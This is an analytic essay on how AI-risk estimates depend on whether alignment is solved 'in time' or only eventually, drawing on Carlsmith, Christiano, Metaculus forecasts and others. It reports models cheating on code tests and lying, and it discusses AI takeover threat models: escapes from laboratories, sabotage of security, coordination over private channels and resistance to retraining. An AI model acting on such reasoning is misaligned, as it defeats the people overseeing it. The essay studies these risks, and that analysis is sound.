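# Solving alignment in time versus solving it eventually: the timing condition in AI risk estimates

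## What "if alignment is solved" can mean

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, and not to seek power against their interests. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for systems far more capable than people, and some researchers think that failure could end in human extinction. People who estimate this risk sometimes also estimate how much of it would remain if alignment were solved. The second estimate is ambiguous because "solved" can mean that a method exists to be found, that somebody eventually finds it, or that developers find it and use it before it is too late to help. A person can be almost sure that a method exists and still doubt that anyone will have it working in time.

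### The basic terms

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) adopts a narrow technical definition in which a system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. An aligned system can therefore serve bad goals if those people have them, and it can fail at what it tries to do. For example, an AI running a power grid could be aligned and still burn out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance.

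People worry about misalignment because of what a very capable system might do in pursuit of goals nobody intended. Having power and resources and not being switched off help with almost any goal. A system with unintended goals would therefore have some reason to gather power and resist correction, and one capable enough to overpower humanity might do so. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend this argument as credible but don't claim it is established. They discuss the objections that extreme power may be no more useful than moderate power for most goals, and that real systems may act on a jumble of habits rather than consistently pursue one goal. They reply that extreme power does help with open-ended goals, and that a system able to plan would notice this.

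AI takeover is the outcome in which AI systems gain control of the world against human intentions. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, prefers the phrase "loss of control" because a takeover need not be plotted by a single system. Many systems with different aims could collectively hold all the power while still competing with one another. He does not count power that people hand over voluntarily, though such handovers can make a later seizure easier.

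An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Under the second part of this definition, a takeover that left people alive but permanently excluded from decisions would qualify. So might a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even if no misaligned AI was involved.

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given another. For example, the probability of an accident given ice is the share of icy winter days on which an accident happens. It doesn't measure how often the road freezes. Similarly, the probability of AI catastrophe given solved alignment, or the remaining risk, is the share of futures with solved alignment that still end in catastrophe. Someone who thinks a solution very unlikely can still estimate this risk, but a low estimate doesn't make the overall risk low if alignment will probably go unsolved.

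### Why estimators condition on solved alignment

An overall estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe combines dangers with different causes and remedies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes loss of control as a malfunction, separate from malicious use and from systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) groups risks by who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, the user intends harm. In misalignment, the AI takes actions that it knows its developer did not intend. Mistakes involve no bad intent, and structural risks arise among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. Conditioning on solved alignment means excluding misalignment and estimating the risk that remains.

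Even if AI systems do what their users want, the remaining risk could be large. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines a doomsday cultist who asks a superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain) for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. A system that does what its user wants will help. Nielsen grants that developers have trained systems to refuse such requests, with some success. He doubts that every system will refuse, because militaries and some open-source groups will want models without such limits, and because removing the limits costs little. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who spent only a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an open model to make it far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. The strongest reply Nielsen considers is that humanity would stop the attack elsewhere, by controlling synthesis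 equipment and screening viral sequences, with AI helping the defenders too. He answers that this works while institutions keep pace, but that superintelligence may advance too fast for them. Nobody can settle that by reasoning alone, and Nielsen himself says that the whole field is still at the stage of toy models.

Concentrated power is the other large risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a few people with a near-monopoly on aligned AGI could subjugate everyone else by force or persuasion. They use "AGI" to mean AI that is superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* adds the risk that AI makes wars more likely and more destructive, even when the systems used to fight them do exactly what their commanders ask. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also lists power concentration among the risks that can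 arise without any single AI system behaving badly.

Estimating the risk that remains if alignment is solved reveals disagreements that a single total hides. Researchers who answered the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which defined misuse and war as separate scenarios, disagreed considerably about which scenarios were most likely. Two of them could report the same overall risk while one feared mainly takeover and the other mainly war, but their estimates given solved alignment would differ. Someone whose estimate drops almost to zero has a strong case for putting most resources into alignment research, while someone whose estimate hardly changes should want most of them to go to treaties, biosecurity and limits on who controls AI.

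Solving alignment can change the risk of misuse, so the remaining risk is not just the total minus the misalignment risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a would-be tyrant needs AI that obeys. If nobody can align AGI, nobody can use it to carry out a deliberate plan, so solving alignment makes possible a catastrophe that failure would have prevented. They think some alignment methods may avoid this problem, but many current ones probably do not. An estimator who assumes alignment is solved therefore has to re-estimate the risk of misuse given AI that obeys, and may arrive at a higher figure.

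### Three readings of "solved"

All of this leaves open what the condition requires. The ordinary phrase "if alignment is solved" covers at least three different claims.

- *Solvable in principle*: some method of aligning very capable AI exists to be found, whether or not anyone finds it.
- *Solved eventually*: someone finds a working method at some date, with no limit on how late.
- *Solved in time*: someone finds a working method, and developers use it, before the deadline. The deadline is the point after which a missing solution can no longer prevent the catastrophe in question.

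The history of diabetes shows the difference between solving a problem eventually and solving it in time. In 1919 a child with type 1 diabetes usually died within a year or two. A treatment was already possible, because the pancreases of healthy animals contained insulin. Researchers in Toronto extracted it in 1921, and in January 1922 doctors injected a fourteen-year-old boy, Leonard Thompson, who lived for another thirteen years. For a child who died in 1920, the disease was treatable in principle and medicine did eventually learn to treat it, but neither fact helped that child. The same discovery came in time for Thompson, so "in time" is meaningful only when we specify whose deadline we mean. Even after the discovery, a child in a distant town in the spring of 1922 still needed a supply of insulin and a doctor who knew the dose. AI has the same gap between finding a method and using it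 in the systems that need it, here called the adoption lag.

If people solve alignment in time, they solve it at some date, and if they solve it at some date, a method existed to be found. The reverse doesn't hold for either step. A method might exist that would take forty years of work that nobody ever does, because the money went elsewhere or because no one was left to do it. And people might find a working method a year after an AI system has spread beyond their control. Carlsmith allows for this last case even under his own definition of solving the problem, which requires safe access to the main benefits of superintelligent agents. One developer can gain that access when it is already too late to stop a loss of control that began somewhere else.

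Showing that no alignment method exists would also show that nobody will find one in time, but showing only that the work will come too late leaves open whether it can be done. The essay *P(doom|AGI) is high* says that alignment "might actually be impossible" and, within a few lines, that "we need more time". More time helps only if a method exists, so these are separate grounds for worry, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

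Much writing on AI risk clearly fits one reading. *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* refers to solving the problem "before superintelligent AI kills everyone", which means solving it in time, with the catastrophe as the deadline. *AI safety and timelines*, a 2022 Metaculus essay based on the site's forecasts, discusses a question with an earlier deadline. It asks whether people will solve the control problem, which includes alignment and ways of constraining what an AI can do, before the first AGI. A solution that arrived after the first AGI but before superintelligence would count as a "no". A forecaster could therefore answer "almost certainly not" and still be quite confident that alignment is solvable, that someone will solve it, and even that they will do so before there are systems that could overpower humanity.

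*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes the most direct case against solvability in principle. Its evidence includes theorems showing that no general procedure can check, for every sufficiently expressive system, whether it will stay within a given specification in all the situations it may meet. The theorems rule out a procedure that can certify every possible system, but they don't rule out building one that behaves well. Großmann grants that they describe worst cases and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable. He replies that near-perfect may not be good enough, because a tiny failure rate adds up over millions of uses. Whether he is denying solvability in the sense used here depends on what counts as a working method. His case is strong if a method must come with a proof that covers every circumstance, but the theorems leave the matter open if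 it only has to keep very capable systems from seizing power.

His other claim, that alignment would not be enough even if someone achieved it, is independent of this and concerns the remaining risk. He argues that well-behaved systems can produce bad results together, and cites experiments in which groups of AI agents did worse on ethical measures than single agents. He also says that none of these studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The studies give some reason to think that the remaining risk is above zero, but they are almost no help in estimating its size.

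### Why the remaining risk differs

If someone estimating AI risk learns only that alignment is solvable in principle, they can rule out the futures in which the task was impossible from the start, but not those in which developers build dangerous systems before they know how to align them. Most of the takeover risk remains, as do the risks of misuse and war. Someone who already thought the problem was solvable has learned nothing new and should not change their estimate.

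Knowing that people solve alignment in time is much more informative than knowing only that they solve it eventually. By definition, they are using the method while it can still prevent the takeover in question, so that route to catastrophe largely closes. The remaining risks are roughly those that conditioning was meant to isolate: a cultist's virus, a lasting dictatorship, an automated war, and harms that no single system causes.

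"Solved eventually" falls between the two, and the medical comparison doesn't fit it. The death of a child in 1920 did not stop the work in Toronto, but human extinction would stop alignment research. If people find a method at some date, AI cannot have killed everyone before then. Assuming an eventual solution therefore excludes futures with early extinction, which makes the remaining risk look lower even though a late discovery protected nobody. The assumption still allows futures in which survivors of a takeover found a method but had no power to apply it, and futures in which the method arrived when an uncontrolled system was already loose. A low estimate under this assumption reflects the fact that researchers had to survive to find a method, so it is not evidence that late solutions are safe.

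The difference between solving alignment in time and solving it eventually also depends on whether AI development continues in the meantime. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a prominent critic of AI development, which wants all such development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". If every developer stopped, any solution would be in time, however late it came, because no deadline would arrive before it. While development continues, the size of the difference depends on the relative speeds of AI development and alignment research.

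Most people's estimates of the remaining risk will be highest if they assume only that alignment is solvable in principle and lowest if they assume it is solved in time, but logic doesn't require that order. Someone who thought that misaligned systems would rarely seize power and that obedient ones would reliably serve tyrants could, without contradiction, give a higher figure for the case where alignment is solved in time. Few people who publish estimates seem to hold both views, but a reader should check before assuming that "solved in time" means "safe".

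Anyone making or judging such an estimate should first state the deadline and what must be finished by then. Without that, they can't interpret other people's figures, which often leave the deadline unstated, or catch arguments that move from "solvable" to "solved in time". They should then separately calculate the chance that a solution arrives before the deadline and weigh it against the evidence on how fast each kind of work is moving. They should estimate the remaining risk last, because it depends on how the condition is read.

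## Choosing the deadline and what must be finished by it

Suppose two researchers bet on whether developers will solve alignment in time. In March a laboratory publishes a method that works on its best model. In December AI systems become capable of overpowering humanity, and a rival company has never used the method. One researcher claims to have won because the method was published before December, the other because the rival's systems were still unsafe. Both claims are reasonable because the researchers forgot to agree on which event would close the bet, what developers had to have done by then, and who would decide.

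### Candidate deadlines

The deadline for preventing an AI takeover is roughly when AI systems become able to carry one out. That moment might go unrecognised, so people often set the deadline by events that are easier to date.

Some of these events are steps in the development of one system. A company trains a model, starts using it internally, and later may release it to the public. Release is the easiest step for outsiders to observe, but a model could do serious damage before then, so an alignment method finished the week before release could come too late. Carlsmith worries about behaviours such as manipulating a training process and trying to escape from an operating environment. In the most extreme case he describes, an AI that nobody is using yet escapes from a high-security laboratory during safety tests and takes over.

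Requiring a method before training begins would cover that case, but it would also count a lot of ordinary engineering as failure. Developers often find a fault by testing a trained model, then correct it with further training. If the corrected model never does any harm, most people would say the solution came in time. Setting the deadline at internal use allows such repairs but doesn't cover an escape during testing. All three versions also need a definition of a dangerous system, because companies train and release many models that aren't dangerous.

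Other deadlines depend on what AI can do anywhere in the world. Forecasters use "the first AGI" for several different events. According to the Metaculus essay of 2022, the site's question on the first AGI required a single software system that meets four criteria. The hardest may be a text-based Turing test, in which the system has to pass for a person in conversation. The others cover mathematics, common-sense reasoning about language, and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. A system could meet all four criteria and pose no threat to humanity, or be dangerous and still fail the video game.

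The longer the gap between AGI and superintelligence, the more it matters which one is chosen as the deadline. In April 2022 forecasters gave even odds that superintelligence would follow the first AGI within six months, so the two deadlines almost coincided. By October 2025 the median Metaculus forecast for the gap between "weak" AGI and superintelligence was 32.8 months, with a range from about nine months to more than eleven years. If the gap is 32.8 months, a working alignment method that arrives 20 months after weak AGI misses the first deadline but meets the second by about a year.

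Superintelligence could come before or after AI systems are able to take over. Weaker systems might manage a takeover if people had given them enough control. Carlsmith points out that AIs could more easily sabotage a laboratory's security if they did most of the security work, and more easily coerce people if they ran the army and the police. But a superintelligence that could overpower today's world might not overpower the better-defended world of the time when it is built.

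The table gives a solution that meets each deadline and a later one that misses it.

| Deadline | Meets it | Misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training a dangerous system | Developers have the method when the training run starts | They find a fault in the trained model and correct it before anyone uses it |
| Before internal use | They correct the model before staff give it any work | They correct it after months of harmless use inside the company |
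| Before public release | They correct it before customers can use it | They correct it in an update, before it has caused any harm |
| Before "weak" AGI | They have the method before any system passes the four tests | They find it a year later, with superintelligence still two years away |
| Before superintelligence | They have it before any AI is far better than the best humans in nearly every domain | They find it afterwards, while other defences still hold that AI in check |
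| Before AI systems can take over | They have it while people could still stop any attempt | They find it when only the AI systems' own choices prevent a takeover |

In the last case, a late method might still help if the systems let people retrain them. But a misaligned system that could overpower humanity would have little reason to allow retraining.

### When AI systems could take over

In his 2024 notes on the alignment problem, Carlsmith uses the term "vulnerability-to-alignment condition" for a state in which AI systems have the option of taking over, with some chance of success, so that what happens next depends on their motives. He lists four ways to stay safe. People can keep the world out of this condition altogether, in which case the deadline never arrives. If they do enter it, they can make sure that the systems won't try to take over, or that any attempt fails. The fourth way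 is to make the takeover somehow acceptable, which he regards as an extreme last resort.

How well an AI must be aligned depends on how easily it could take over. Carlsmith's account of an AI's incentives includes how much it values the world after a successful takeover, how much it values its best alternative, how strongly it objects to the steps along the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how much it would mind failing. When success is almost certain by many different routes, the AI can find one that avoids whatever it objects to, and it hardly needs to consider failure. Developers then have to make it content with a world it doesn't control, or averse to controlling one. When a takeover is difficult, an aversion to lying or to harming people may be enough to stop it. So an alignment method can be adequate one year and inadequate the next, even if the AI's motives stay the same, because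 people have put AI in charge of more things.

*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying to.

- *Unilateral*: a single AI could take over without the cooperation of any other.
- *Coordination*: a group of AIs could take over by working together, and they are able to work together.
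- *Short-term correlation*: humans would lose all power if many AIs sought it within a short period, even without coordinating.
- *Long-term correlation*: the same would happen even if the attempts came a long time apart.

Each of these could arrive at a different date, or never. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent the unilateral kind, and may be able to, by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to any one system. The coordination kind is harder to prevent because much of the defence against powerful AI may itself be powerful AI. For example, it might take a superintelligent system to stop a superintelligent hacker. If only agents B, C and D can stop agent A, then all four together might be able to overpower everyone else. The agents would still need a way to coordinate, so people might be able to reduce the risk by denying them private channels, or by relying more on defensive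 tools that aren't agents. Carlsmith doubts that this will work against highly superintelligent systems, and he thinks the coordination kind will probably arrive eventually if development continues.

AIs that cannot coordinate could still seek power separately at about the same time. A war or a natural disaster could make power-seeking more attractive to many systems at once, and one system's visible attempt could prompt others to join in. If two AIs escape from a laboratory six months apart, people have time to deal with the first before the second escapes, but they might not cope with two escapes in the same week. Someone who chooses "before AI systems can take over" as a deadline should therefore say whether they mean takeover by a single AI or by a group. They might expect that no single AI will ever be able to take over alone, but that a group will be able to within a decade.

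### Avoiding, handling and solving the problem

Carlsmith counts the alignment problem as solved when two goals are met. The first is safety, meaning that people don't lose control to AI systems that act against human intentions. The second is access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, such as cures for diseases. A totalitarian regime that could have cured cancer with its AI but used it for repression instead would still meet the second goal, because that goal doesn't require anyone to use the AI well.

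His later essay sorts outcomes into four categories. People have failed if they lose control. They have *avoided* the problem if they keep control without building superintelligent agents, as is the case today. They have *handled* it if they build such agents and keep control but can't safely use the agents' main abilities. For example, they might be able to trust the agents only with mathematical research, or only in a very restrictive environment. They have *solved* it if they build the agents, keep control, have access to the benefits, and can safely get the agents to use their main beneficial abilities. His notes use "handled" more broadly, for every case in which people build superintelligent agents without a takeover, which includes solving the problem.

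Carlsmith thinks people might avoid the problem and still get many of the benefits, with less danger, by using large numbers of fast AI agents only somewhat smarter than humans. He is less sure that people can keep avoiding it, since someone may eventually build the more powerful agents.

Under this definition, "not solved" covers some safe futures. If governments banned superintelligent agents and nobody ever broke the ban, the problem would remain unsolved in Carlsmith's sense, but there would be no takeover. An estimator who assumed that every unsolved future ends in takeover would wrongly count this one as a catastrophe.

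The definition also can't be used with a deadline set before the first superintelligence exists, because it requires people to have built superintelligent agents. "Solved before superintelligence" makes sense only if "solved" means having a method ready but not yet having used it on superintelligent systems.

### What must be finished

In his notes, Carlsmith breaks an AI safety goal into six components and gives the standard that solving the problem requires for each.

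| Component | What it covers | Standard for solving the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Capability profile | What the AI is able to do | It plans over long periods, understands its strategic situation and has vastly superhuman general abilities |
| Safety properties | What the AI must not do | It doesn't cause or take part in a bad takeover |
| Elicitation | What people can get it to do | Enough to contribute significantly to the main benefits |
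| Competitiveness | How the method compares with other ways to build similar AI | Good enough that no other developer causes a takeover with less safe systems |
| Verification | How confident people want to be that all this holds | None strictly necessary |
| Scaling | How confident they want to be that the method works on more capable models | None strictly necessary |

Solving alignment in time involves several stages of work. Someone has to find a method, check that it works, and make it affordable. Every developer who matters then has to adopt it, and it may have to keep working as systems become more capable.

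*Knowing a method* means being able to carry it out on systems with the relevant abilities. A technique that works only on chatbots doesn't qualify if the danger comes from systems that can outplan their supervisors. The method doesn't have to produce perfect motives. Carlsmith rejects the standard of "complete alignment", which requires an AI to fully share the values that people would endorse after ideal reflection. He thinks an honest question-answerer would probably be enough, if people could make the AI's actions depend on its answers.

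Carlsmith's definition doesn't require anyone to check that an AI is safe, because a safe AI is safe whether or not anyone knows it. But a company needs evidence of safety before deciding to use a model, and anyone who has to settle a bet needs evidence too. Carlsmith distinguishes checking what an AI produces from checking the process that produced it. Engineers can test a new battery without knowing anything about its designer, but when a system gives advice that nobody can test, people need reasons to trust the system itself. He sees much of the alignment problem as learning to rely less on direct tests as AI advances beyond what they can check. Someone writing a condition has to choose whether to require only that the method works, which includes futures where developers were merely lucky, or also that developers have good reason to believe it works.

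How much extra time and resources a developer can devote to safety, often called the alignment tax, depends on the competition. If a safety method made an AI run 10% slower, a company with a year's lead could accept that, but one with a week's lead might not. The strictest standard Carlsmith considers is that the tax be low enough for a careful developer to keep up with even extremely reckless ones. He requires only that it be low enough, given the actual competitors, that nobody loses control.

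Carlsmith's later definition differs most from "solved in time" on *adoption*, because his requires only one developer to succeed. For alignment to be solved in time, every developer who could build a system able to take over has to use a working method, or someone has to stop those who don't. Most developers have a reason to use one, since they too would lose control if their system took over, and Carlsmith thinks better information and shared techniques could persuade some who start out careless. The computer scientist Stuart Russell is less hopeful about voluntary adoption. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he believes companies could make AI safe but won't do so without regulation, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risk levels society accepts elsewhere.

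Whether a method *works on more capable systems* matters if the risk estimate covers a long period. Carlsmith doesn't require a method that works at every level of ability or keeps the world safe forever. He expects the first safe superintelligences to help align the next ones, or to warn people if they don't know how. This is reasonable if the question is whether people survive the arrival of superintelligence. If the estimate covers the next hundred years, the method and whatever replaces it have to keep working for that long.

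### Forecasts and OpenAI's four-year goal

One well-known forecast, Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved*, already has a deadline, since the solution must come before the creation of "weak" AGI. Forecasters gave this a 10% probability in April 2022. In November 2025, the median of 212 forecasters was 1% and the mean was 4.5%. A few optimists could explain the gap. If fifteen had answered 50% and everyone else 1%, the mean would have been about 4.5%.

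The 1% is easy to misread. It covers other ways of controlling AI as well as alignment, and it excludes solutions found after AGI but before superintelligence. The 2022 essay also describes the forecast as the chance that the problem "will be considered solved", which makes it partly a forecast about opinion. Researchers might have a method that works and still disagree about whether it does. Using the 1% in a calculation requires checking the question's fine print for who decides whether the problem is solved, and whether a method has to be in use or only known.

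The fall from 10% to 1% could have happened without forecasters losing confidence in alignment research. They may have come to expect weak AGI sooner, which would leave less time for the same work. Such expectations can change quickly. The median date for the first AGI moved from 2043 to 2037 while the essay was being written.

In July 2023 OpenAI set a different type of deadline when it announced a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that would try to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. The AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the plan to first build a trustworthy AI about as good as a human alignment researcher, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. The four-year deadline was not tied to when superintelligence would arrive. The team could have met it and still been too late if superintelligence had arrived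 in 2026, or missed it by years and still been in time if superintelligence arrives in 2035. The plan also contained an earlier deadline, because the team had to be able to trust the automated researcher before relying on its work.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when both of its leaders resigned. Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic, a competing AI company. NMorrison (2023) had asked on Metaculus, in *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, whether OpenAI would announce success by 30 June 2027. In September 2025, 215 forecasters put the chance at 1%. The forecast for the control problem was also 1%, but this one covers only an announcement by OpenAI. A solution from Anthropic wouldn't count, nor would one that OpenAI kept secret, and a company can announce a solution that doesn't work. The end of the team that set the goal is probably reason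 enough for a forecast of 1%, whatever one thinks about alignment.

Forecasts can differ greatly depending on who judges alignment and by what standard. The median forecast on another Metaculus question from the same time was that 40.6% of AI alignment experts in a 2029 survey would consider the techniques of the day sufficient. Only 35 people had answered, and "sufficient" for the systems of 2029 may be a much lower standard than a solution for superintelligence. Still, readers could not infer this result from the two forecasts of 1%.

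None of these questions covers adoption. The closest was whether any leading AI laboratory would have no internal safety team. A group of 35 forecasters put the chance of this at 64% for 2026, 37% for 2030 and 20% for 2036. A laboratory without a safety team could still use a method developed elsewhere, but these forecasts make it risky to assume that every developer would.

A question about solving alignment in time might read: "When a group of AI systems first becomes able to overpower humanity, will every developer of such systems be using a method that keeps them from seeking power?" This has a definite answer, but it may be impossible to confirm at the time. A forecasting site would need a substitute, such as a named panel's yearly judgment of whether each leading developer has met a published standard. That would be easier to resolve, but it would be a less direct measure of what people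 want to know.

### One deadline or many

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about alignment, thinks one deadline matters far more than the rest. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) warns that people will be working with crude methods "on the first critical try", meaning the first attempt at which failure would leave nobody able to try again. His example is neural networks, most of which used a complicated and fragile function called the sigmoid for decades. The ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative number and leaves positive numbers unchanged, is far simpler and works much better, but researchers took decades to discover it and establish its value. Yudkowsky fears that simple, robust alignment methods will also turn up decades late.

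Carlsmith argues that having to succeed on the first critical try is worrying only if failure is reasonably likely. Taking a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the water might be poisoned, but it almost certainly isn't. He adds that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that resemble the real ones. They can also learn from failures that don't end the world, such as by catching an AI trying to take over. The disagreement is about whether practice on weaker systems resembles the real thing closely enough.

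Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has accused Yudkowsky of sliding from "you have to get the first critical try right" to "you can't learn anything beforehand". When Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2026 with *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, readers argued about whether the accusation was fair. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he has always asked whether people can learn *enough*. One compared Christiano's objection to Bob telling Alice that selling paintings brings in money, when she had asked whether she would sell enough of them to pay her rent. The defenders' reply seems fair, but as another reader pointed out, the dispute is about how much of what people learn from weaker systems carries over, and the essay doesn't settle that.

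Another exchange in that discussion distinguishes a critical try from a time limit. If people can send missions to deflect an approaching asteroid, they may get several attempts, one or none, depending on how fast they work. If their plan is a shield close to the Earth, they can't see whether it works until the asteroid arrives, however early they finish it. Alignment could resemble either case. If the main obstacle is a shortage of time, slowing AI development allows more attempts. If the obstacle is that people can test a method only on a system able to take over, extra time helps only to the extent that they can use it to build more realistic tests.

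Many researchers now expect to have plenty of attempts at alignment. Leike told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards incrementally as their models improve. In his post *Alignment is not solved*, he lists faults in early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, or training by reward: Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on tests of its code, and OpenAI's o3 often lied. Neither fault was critical, so developers could study it and change the next model. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough, goes further and argues that people can fail at alignment many times and recover, because no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. New models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far been only modestly better than their predecessors.

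These reasons are stronger against a single AI that leaps ahead of the world than against a group of systems that could take over together, because smooth progress can also produce such a group. Leike himself says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", since current models aren't really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects many methods to start failing once models are far beyond human ability. Success with one model also doesn't guarantee success with the next. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes.

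There may also be more than one critical try. If the first AI that could take over doesn't, someone may later build a more powerful one that presents new problems, just as deflecting an asteroid with ten years' notice wouldn't guarantee deflecting one with six months' notice. Calling the point of no return the "first" try can also mislead, because developers would by then have tried to align a long series of weaker systems, though they would get no further tries if they failed at this one.

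Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, has suggested that "solving the alignment problem" may be an unclear way to state the goal. Engineers launching the first rocket to the moon need it to get there, but they don't need to establish beforehand that they have solved "the rocket alignment problem". Similarly, what matters is whether an AI works as intended. He says that even the first AGI may be the wrong focus, and that a better measure might be how much of what AI systems control ends up serving human purposes.

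Defining "solved in time" to mean that AI systems never take over captures what people care about, but it makes a poor condition for a risk estimate. The risk of takeover given a solution is then zero by definition, whether developers had a sound method or were lucky. To estimate how much protection a method gives, one has to describe the method separately from the outcome.

The condition also has to specify whether it covers a single moment or a period. "Developers are using a working method when AI systems first become able to take over" could be true even if a more capable system took over five years later. "From then until 2100, every system able to take over is aligned" rules that out. This second condition is less likely to be true, and how much less likely depends on how many such systems people build and how much success in aligning one improves the chances of aligning the next.

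## How published estimates build timing in

Published estimates of AI risk rarely state the chance that developers solve alignment in time. They usually make an assumption about it, which may be implicit in an end date, a comparison of how hard two tasks are, or a word like "can". Four estimates show how much the time period varies. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives about 5% for the years up to 2070. In April 2023, Paul Christiano gave 46% for the ten years after AI makes human labour obsolete. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, gives at least 5% over a few thousand years. The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog gave 2.6% with no end date. The figures also cover different disasters, so comparing them doesn't show who is more optimistic.

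### An end date on the calendar

Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power would do for them. His argument has six premises, all of which must come true by 2070. He estimated the probability of each premise given the earlier ones, then multiplied the six probabilities.

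| Premise | Probability | Chance that everything so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
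| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He was not confident in these numbers, and his range for the total was 0.1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. His note about the change doesn't include new values for the separate premises, so the table shows his 2021 estimates.

The premise in the third row concerns alignment. It is true if safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that somebody would still want to use, and false if the two are about equally hard. It doesn't specify when anyone finds an alignment method. For example, dangerous systems might become affordable in 2040, and a laboratory might work out how to align them in 2045. If the method triples the cost, safe systems are still much harder to build, so the premise stays true even though the laboratory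 has solved the problem. If the method adds little cost, the premise is true for five years and false afterwards, and its wording doesn't make clear which period counts.

Carlsmith considers time in choosing 40%. He says 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling an AI's objectives, and that alignment may not be "that hard" by the time anyone can build the systems. Earlier he asks whether people who know how to build them will also know how to make them safe. He notes that safety generally takes extra work. It is easier to build a plane that flies than one that flies reliably in bad weather, and easier to start a nuclear chain reaction than to build a safe reactor. Most technologies became safe only after accidents, and he thinks AI leaves less room for accidents because a system that can copy itself and resist correction behaves more like an escaped virus than a collapsed bridge.

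So the 40% combines a belief about which comes first with beliefs about cost, testing and how far people can limit what a system encounters, and a reader can't separate them. The other 60% includes futures where alignment was never much of a problem, so it is not his probability that developers solve alignment in time.

Readers can easily supply their own timing assumption without noticing. One reader who reworked the argument gave this premise 55%, and explained the other 45% by the possibility that people "could eventually solve" some of the subproblems. That is a reason to expect a solution eventually, but not necessarily in time. The reader's total was 14%, and part of the difference from 5% may be due to interpreting the premise differently.

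A late solution can still prevent the catastrophe at the fifth row. Carlsmith would prefer failures to show up in training or testing, when developers have the most control, but he doesn't assume that catastrophe is inevitable once a power-seeking system is in use. People might still correct such failures after they get worse, if they dealt with at least one of the causes: the difficulty of alignment, the incentives to deploy anyway, or the number of developers in a position to take the risk. A method that arrived in 2050, two years after a trillion-dollar disaster, could therefore still reduce the total risk. The effective deadline in this estimate is the permanent loss of human power, which may come years after the first dangerous system.

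The 2070 cutoff also lowers the estimate for reasons unrelated to alignment. Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that dangerous systems would not be affordable by then, in which case there would be no such systems to align. Assuming that they will be affordable raises his original estimate from 5.1% to about 7.9%. The estimate also counts only catastrophes that happen by 2070, so it would exclude a takeover in 2073 by systems built in 2065. Carlsmith chose the date because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see it, and he says that his main arguments don't depend on it. With a cutoff of 2100, the same beliefs about alignment would have produced a higher estimate.

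His total doesn't measure how much risk would remain after a solution, because it covers only catastrophes from misaligned systems that seek power and leaves out misuse and war. It is also a lower bound on the risk he meant to estimate, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity even if nobody had a strong incentive to. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

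### Ten years after powerful AI

Christiano included other dangers, and his estimate covers the ten years after AI becomes powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, rather than a period with fixed dates. If AI reached that point in 2060 instead of 2030, the ten years would start in 2060 too. The extra thirty years would lower the risk only if people used them well.

| Outcome | Probability |
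|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter ones that they build do | 7% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| People ruin the future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments | 15% |
| Humanity has irreversibly damaged its future | 46% |

The first row includes any takeover that happens before human mental work is obsolete, so the deadline for aligning those systems can fall before the ten years begin. Christiano didn't originally give the two takeover figures an end date. When a reader asked, he said he expected almost all the takeover risk to fall within the ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to draw the distinction.

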